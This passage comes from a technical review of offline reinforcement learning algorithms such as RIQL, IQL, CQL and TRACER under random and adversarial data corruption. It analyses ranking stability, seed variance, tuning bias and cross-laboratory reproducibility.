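Only seven of the 5,040 possible orders of seven algorithms agree this closely with a given ranking, so the agreement is very unlikely to be luck.

Adding the Decision Transformer (DT) and UWMSG lowers the correlation to 0.88, mainly because UWMSG drops from fifth place to eighth. The correlation is similar, at 0.90, in Xu and colleagues' results for eight algorithms on nine tasks. There, RIQL moves the most, from sixth place under random corruption to fourth under adversarial corruption.

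Spearman's correlation does not account for the size of the gaps between scores. BC and EDAC are only 0.2 points apart under random corruption, but their swap in rank lowers the correlation as much as a swap between RIQL and IQL would, even though those two are 16.4 points apart.

### Better data and stronger corruption

Under random corruption, the rankings on medium-replay and medium-expert data have a correlation of 0.89. The main change is that CQL falls from third place to fifth, behind SQL and BC. It falls behind BC mainly because of its scores with corrupted states, which average 21.5 on the medium-expert datasets compared with BC's 70.2, although CQL is well ahead of BC when the actions or rewards are corrupted. It falls behind SQL because of its scores with corrupted next states, which average 54.2 compared with SQL's 82.5. On Walker2d with corrupted states, BC has the highest score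 of all seven algorithms, 106.2 compared with RIQL's 101.3.

Yang and colleagues also doubled the corruption scale on Walker2d and Hopper. The next table gives averages over those two tasks.

| Algorithm | Random, scale 1 | Adversarial, scale 1 | Random, scale 2 | Adversarial, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 70.5 | 66.0 | 71.6 | 46.6 |
| IQL | 47.6 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 20.8 |
| CQL | 41.9 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 23.6 |
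| SQL | 35.1 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 8.7 |
| EDAC | 24.1 | 23.4 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| BC | 17.9 | 15.8 | 16.8 | 13.9 |
| MSG | 16.6 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 |

At scale 1, the correlation between the random and adversarial rankings on these tasks is again 0.96. At scale 2 it falls to 0.64, a level of agreement that about 7 per cent of randomly shuffled rankings would match or exceed. RIQL still ranks first, but SQL drops from third under random corruption to sixth under adversarial corruption. Most of SQL's decline comes from false rewards. When the adversarial scale doubles, its score with false rewards falls from 78.1 to −0.3 on Walker2d and from 57.9 to 0.6 on Hopper.

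CQL is ahead of IQL under adversarial corruption at both scales, so the larger scale does not explain its lead. That lead, and therefore CQL's second place, comes entirely from the adversarial attack on states, which usually did less harm than random noise. Without state corruption, IQL averages 32.9 and CQL 30.1 at scale 1, and the two are almost level at scale 2 (12.5 for IQL and 12.1 for CQL).

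The scale-2 results may also contain a copying error, because CQL and MSG have identical entries on Hopper with adversarial rewards (22.9, with a standard deviation of 1.1). If CQL's entry is the wrong one, CQL would still rank above IQL unless the correct score were below about 0.6.

Part of the low correlation at scale 2 comes from comparing algorithms that have all failed, and their order is no help in choosing one. The four lowest averages under adversarial corruption are between 8.0 and 13.9. With adversarial corruption of the actions on Walker2d, all seven algorithms score below 10. EDAC is nominally the best at 9.2 and RIQL is next at 7.9, although RIQL scored 66.1 in the same test at scale 1.

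### What the averages hide

Algorithms can keep the same order when their scores are averaged over four components, even if their order within each component changes. The next table compares the random and adversarial rankings for one component at a time, at scale 1 and over all three locomotion tasks.

| Component | Correlation | Best under random corruption | Best under adversarial corruption |
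|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.82 | RIQL, 39.4 | RIQL, 52.2 |
| Action | 0.93 | EDAC, 77.1 | RIQL, 53.8 |
| Reward | 0.61 | RIQL, 70.5 | RIQL, 65.0 |
| Next state | 0.86 | RIQL, 57.6 | RIQL, 54.0 |

All four correlations are lower than the 0.96 for the overall averages. The correlation for rewards is the lowest, partly because EDAC rises from last place to fourth when sign flips replace random values.

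Which component of the data is corrupted can affect the ranking far more than whether the corruption is random or adversarial. The rankings under random state corruption and random action corruption have a correlation of −0.04, so one does not help predict the other. EDAC ranks last when states are corrupted and first when actions are. Removing EDAC raises the correlation to only 0.54 for the remaining six algorithms. Someone choosing an algorithm would benefit from finding out which part of the data is likely to be wrong before looking at an overall average.

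The leading algorithm changes especially often on Hopper with false states. At scale 1, RIQL leads the seven algorithms under random noise with 62.4, and CQL leads under adversarial corruption with 78.0. At scale 2, IQL leads under random noise with 69.7, and RIQL leads under adversarial corruption with 57.0. A paper that reported only one of these four tests could recommend RIQL, CQL or IQL, depending on the test.

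Ranking the algorithms by the percentage of clean performance they lose also gives a different order. Under random corruption at scale 1, BC moves from fifth place to first, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.61.

### How much a few seeds can show

Training a neural network involves chance, for example in its starting weights and the order of the data, so researchers repeat each run with several random seeds and report the average. Yang and colleagues used four seeds, as did Xu and colleagues. Xu and Chen used three, and the original UWMSG experiments used ten.

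The number after the plus-or-minus sign in these results is usually the standard deviation, $s$, which describes how much individual runs differ. The uncertainty in the average of $n$ runs is a different quantity. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The factor $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution, and it is large when there are few runs because they give a poor estimate of $s$.

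| Seeds | $t_{n-1}$ | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 $s$ |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.59 $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 $s$ |

With four seeds, the interval therefore extends about one and a half times the printed standard deviation in each direction. If the researchers' software divided by $n$ instead of $n-1$ to calculate $s$, the interval is about 15 per cent wider still.

Several of the standard deviations that Yang and colleagues report exceed 20 points. Under adversarial next-state corruption on Hopper, RIQL scored 65.7 with a standard deviation of 21.1, which gives an interval from about 32 to 99. Under random state corruption on Hopper, RIQL scored 62.4 and IQL 52.0, but IQL's standard deviation was 16.6. The interval for the difference runs from about −16 to 37, so these four seeds do not show that RIQL is better in that test.

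The evidence that RIQL and CQL switch places on Hopper is much stronger. With random state corruption, the interval for RIQL's lead over CQL is about 9 to 30 points. With adversarial state corruption, the interval for CQL's lead is about 15 to 40 points. Chance variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal.

The formula can mislead when a few runs fail completely and the rest succeed. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset with random action corruption, RIQL scored 92.6 with a standard deviation of 38.9. Three runs at 112 and one at 34 would produce almost exactly those figures. The interval would run from about 31 to 154. Its upper end would be well above any score in the experiment, and a reader could not tell from the interval that about one run in four fails. With so few seeds, printing every run's score would be more useful than an interval.

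Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the observed scores to see how much their average varies, does not remove the problem. Four scores allow only 35 different samples of size four, and the resulting spread is too small on average. The method works better for an average across all twelve tests, where each redraw can include runs from every test.

Overall averages are also much more precise than individual scores. If the runs in different tests are independent, the standard error of the average under random corruption is about 0.8 points for RIQL and 1.4 for IQL. RIQL leads IQL by 16.4 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. CQL leads SQL by 1.7 points with a standard error of 1.6, so their order could easily change with new seeds. BC's 0.2-point lead over EDAC is negligible.

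These calculations cover only the variation between the researchers' runs. Running new seeds would not reveal whether one algorithm did better because its developers tuned it more carefully.

### How much of the lead comes from tuning

RIQL has three main settings: the number of critics $K$, the quantile $\alpha$ that determines how cautious an estimate to take from them, and the threshold $\delta$ of the Huber loss. Yang and colleagues tried two values of $K$, three of $\alpha$ and four of $\delta$, for a total of 24 combinations. They selected a combination separately for each task, component and type of corruption, choosing nine different ones across the 12 random tests and six across the 12 adversarial tests. For one AntMaze test they used a $\delta$ of 0.05, which is outside the range they list.

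Yang and colleagues describe no comparable search for the baselines. They keep IQL's own two settings fixed throughout ($\tau$ at 0.7 and $\beta$ at 3). The comparison does favour IQL in one respect, because they gave it a deterministic policy after finding that the official version, which outputs a probability distribution over actions, generally did worse on corrupted data. They also found that rescaling the observations helped IQL in most tests, but they included this step in RIQL and not in the baseline.

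Choosing the best of many noisy results makes an algorithm look better than it is. If all 24 combinations of settings were equally good, the highest of their 24 averages would, on average, be about 1.95 standard errors above the true value. RIQL's standard deviation across seeds averages 4.0 points in the random tests and 7.3 in the adversarial ones, so with four seeds the expected exaggeration is about 4 and 7 points. This assumes that Yang and colleagues used the same runs to choose the settings and report the scores, which they do not specify. RIQL's leads over IQL are 16.4 and 23.1 points, so this exaggeration could explain only part of them. Tuning also brings real improvements, and nobody knows how much IQL would have gained from an equal search.

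Changing a single setting can alter an algorithm's score by more than most of the gaps between neighbouring algorithms. For TRACER, the method of Yang, Wang and colleagues, lowering the Huber threshold from 1.0 to 0.01 raised the score on Hopper with adversarial rewards from 51.3 to 82.2, with two seeds at each value. The updated comparison with RIQL gives TRACER 71.7 in this test, without explaining why this differs from 82.2. RIQL's threshold here was 0.1, the lowest value in its listed range, so it might also have benefited from a smaller one.

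Published settings can be difficult to reuse. Yang, Wang and colleagues write that they directly followed RIQL's settings, but the values they print match RIQL's in only five of the 24 tests. The RIQL paper is also inconsistent about the Huber threshold. According to its discussion, a small $\delta$ makes the loss resemble the squared loss, but its formula implies the opposite:

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le \delta \\ |x| - \delta/2 & \text{if } |x| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

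As $\delta$ shrinks, almost every error falls under the second line, and the loss approaches the absolute error. Someone who relied on the discussion would adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

Xu and colleagues also adjusted their Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) to each group of tasks and sometimes to the corrupted component. They adjusted their main baseline, DT, to some extent as well. They chose its sequence length and number of layers after studying how its design affects its robustness, and used the same values for RDT and another transformer, DeFog.

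#### Tuning without a clean simulator

The researchers could compare settings by running each policy in a clean simulator. A hospital or factory with one corrupted dataset has no such simulator, and might not need offline learning if it had one.

A team could hold back some of the data and measure how well each model predicts the recorded actions. This works tolerably for imitation when the errors in the data average zero, but not when they are biased in one direction, as they are under adversarial corruption. If the recorded behaviour is mediocre, the test would also favour behaviour cloning (BC) over an algorithm that had learned to improve on it.

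Another weakness of estimating each policy's return from the dataset is that methods using a critic rely on the same false rewards and next states as the algorithm they are meant to judge. A small set of carefully checked records would help, because the dataset's owner could deliberately corrupt copies of them and see which settings perform best. This requires a reasonable guess about what the real errors look like.

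The most practical option is to fix the settings in advance. Yang and colleagues found that five critics and a threshold of 1 worked well when all four components were corrupted. They also found that RIQL needed less tuning with a probabilistic policy than with a deterministic one, although the deterministic policy could do better on average at higher corruption rates.

A benchmark could test this approach by choosing one combination on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and reporting its score on Hopper, then holding out each of the other two tasks in turn. Every algorithm could get the same number of trials. The scores would measure how well a user can expect an algorithm to perform on a new problem, which the best score for each test does not.

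Computing time is an obstacle to fuller searches. At the speed Yang and colleagues report, one RIQL run takes about 7.7 hours. Trying 24 combinations with four seeds in each of the 24 main tests would take about 17,700 hours, or about two years on one processor of the kind they used.

Deciding when to stop training raises a similar problem. Yang and colleagues compare all algorithms after three million updates, but some baselines get much worse during training on corrupted data. Stopping those earlier would probably raise their scores, but a user without a clean simulator would struggle to tell when to stop.

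### Results from other laboratories

A new run by a different team tests a ranking better than more seeds from the same team. There are fewer such runs than published tables, because some tables reprint earlier scores. For corruption of single components, for example, Yang, Wang and colleagues reprint the RIQL paper's scores for IQL and RIQL, and only their UWMSG scores differ from that paper's.

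In their results, UWMSG averages 27.5 under random corruption and 17.5 under adversarial corruption, compared with 34.0 and 20.0 in the RIQL paper. Most of the difference under random corruption comes from corrupted actions, where UWMSG scored 31.5 rather than 61.2 on Walker2d and 53.4 rather than 82.0 on Hopper. Substituting the new figures raises the correlation between the random and adversarial rankings of nine algorithms from 0.88 to 0.93, so the measured stability of the ranking depends on whose runs one uses.

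TRACER has only a small lead over RIQL when a single component is corrupted. It averages 61.1 under random corruption and 58.1 under adversarial corruption, which is 1.1 and 1.9 points above RIQL. Each lead is only slightly larger than its standard error. The paper counts TRACER as better than RIQL in 18 of 24 tests, but two of those are ties. The RIQL scores come from another laboratory, so any difference in how the two teams ran their experiments would also affect the comparison. UWMSG's scores under random corruption differed by 6.5 points between the two laboratories.

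The evidence for TRACER is better when all four components are corrupted, because Yang, Wang and colleagues ran IQL and RIQL themselves. TRACER's average is higher than RIQL's by 5.2 points (22 per cent) under random corruption and 3.3 points (19 per cent) under adversarial corruption. On Hopper, TRACER stays ahead of RIQL at five rates of random corruption, but its lead shrinks from 35.7 points when 10 per cent of each component is corrupted to 4.1 points at 50 per cent. TRACER takes about twice as long to train.

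In this test, the seven algorithms that learn values rank in the same order under random and adversarial corruption, so the rank correlation is 1. But this order differs from the one for single-component corruption. CQL falls behind MSG and UWMSG, and RIQL leads IQL by only 2.5 points under random corruption and 1.5 under adversarial corruption. On Walker2d under adversarial corruption, IQL scores 16.6 and RIQL 9.2.

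Xu and Chen reran IQL and RIQL on false states alone, so the new scores can be compared directly with the original ones. The table gives averages over the three locomotion tasks.

| False states | Yang and colleagues | Xu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, random | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| RIQL, random | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| IQL, adversarial | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| RIQL, adversarial | 52.2 | 43.2 |

IQL's average score under random corruption is almost the same in both laboratories. RIQL's is 5.9 points lower in the new runs, which puts it slightly behind IQL. RIQL still leads under adversarial corruption, but by 12 points instead of 18. The largest difference is on Walker2d with adversarial states, where RIQL scored 70.0 in the original experiments and 41.9 in the new ones, a gap too large for random seeds to explain.

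Tuning may account for some of this. Xu and Chen kept the settings in the public RIQL code, which may be general defaults rather than those Yang and colleagues selected for each test. That would explain why RIQL's scores fell more than those of IQL, which used one group of settings for every test in the original experiments.

The purpose of these runs was to test sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for network weights where small changes do not increase the training loss much. Each update has two steps. The optimiser moves the weights $\theta$ a distance $\rho_S$ in the direction that increases the loss $L$ fastest,

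$$\theta' = \theta + \rho_S\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert},$$

and then applies the gradient calculated at $\theta'$ to the original weights. Xu and Chen use SAM only for the state-value network, because it helped most there in a test on HalfCheetah. Applying it to the policy or the critic alone lowered RIQL's score.

The next table gives Xu and Chen's averages over false states and a mixture of false states, actions and rewards.

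| Algorithm | Random | Random, with SAM | Adversarial | Adversarial, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

With or without SAM, IQL scores higher than RIQL under random corruption and lower under adversarial corruption. Under random corruption, IQL with SAM beats RIQL without SAM by 10 points, so changing the optimiser helped IQL more than the three modifications that distinguish RIQL from it.

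SAM raised IQL's score in all 12 tests but lowered RIQL's in four of 12, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent for both algorithms. About four-fifths of IQL's total gain under adversarial corruption came from Hopper. On the Hopper mixture, IQL's score rose from 16.3 to 55.3, with a standard deviation of 27.9 over three seeds. The confidence interval for the new score is therefore wider than the range from 0 to 100. Xu and Chen also tuned $\rho_S$, a setting the unmodified algorithms don't have, separately for each task and type of corruption.

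The ranking of DT and RIQL also differs between laboratories. With randomly corrupted states, actions and rewards on the full medium-replay datasets, Yang and colleagues found RIQL ahead of DT by 60.9 to 44.2, while Xu and colleagues found DT slightly ahead, by 48.9 to 47.0. Xu and colleagues trained RIQL for less time and used a different storage format, and either difference may account for much of the reversal.
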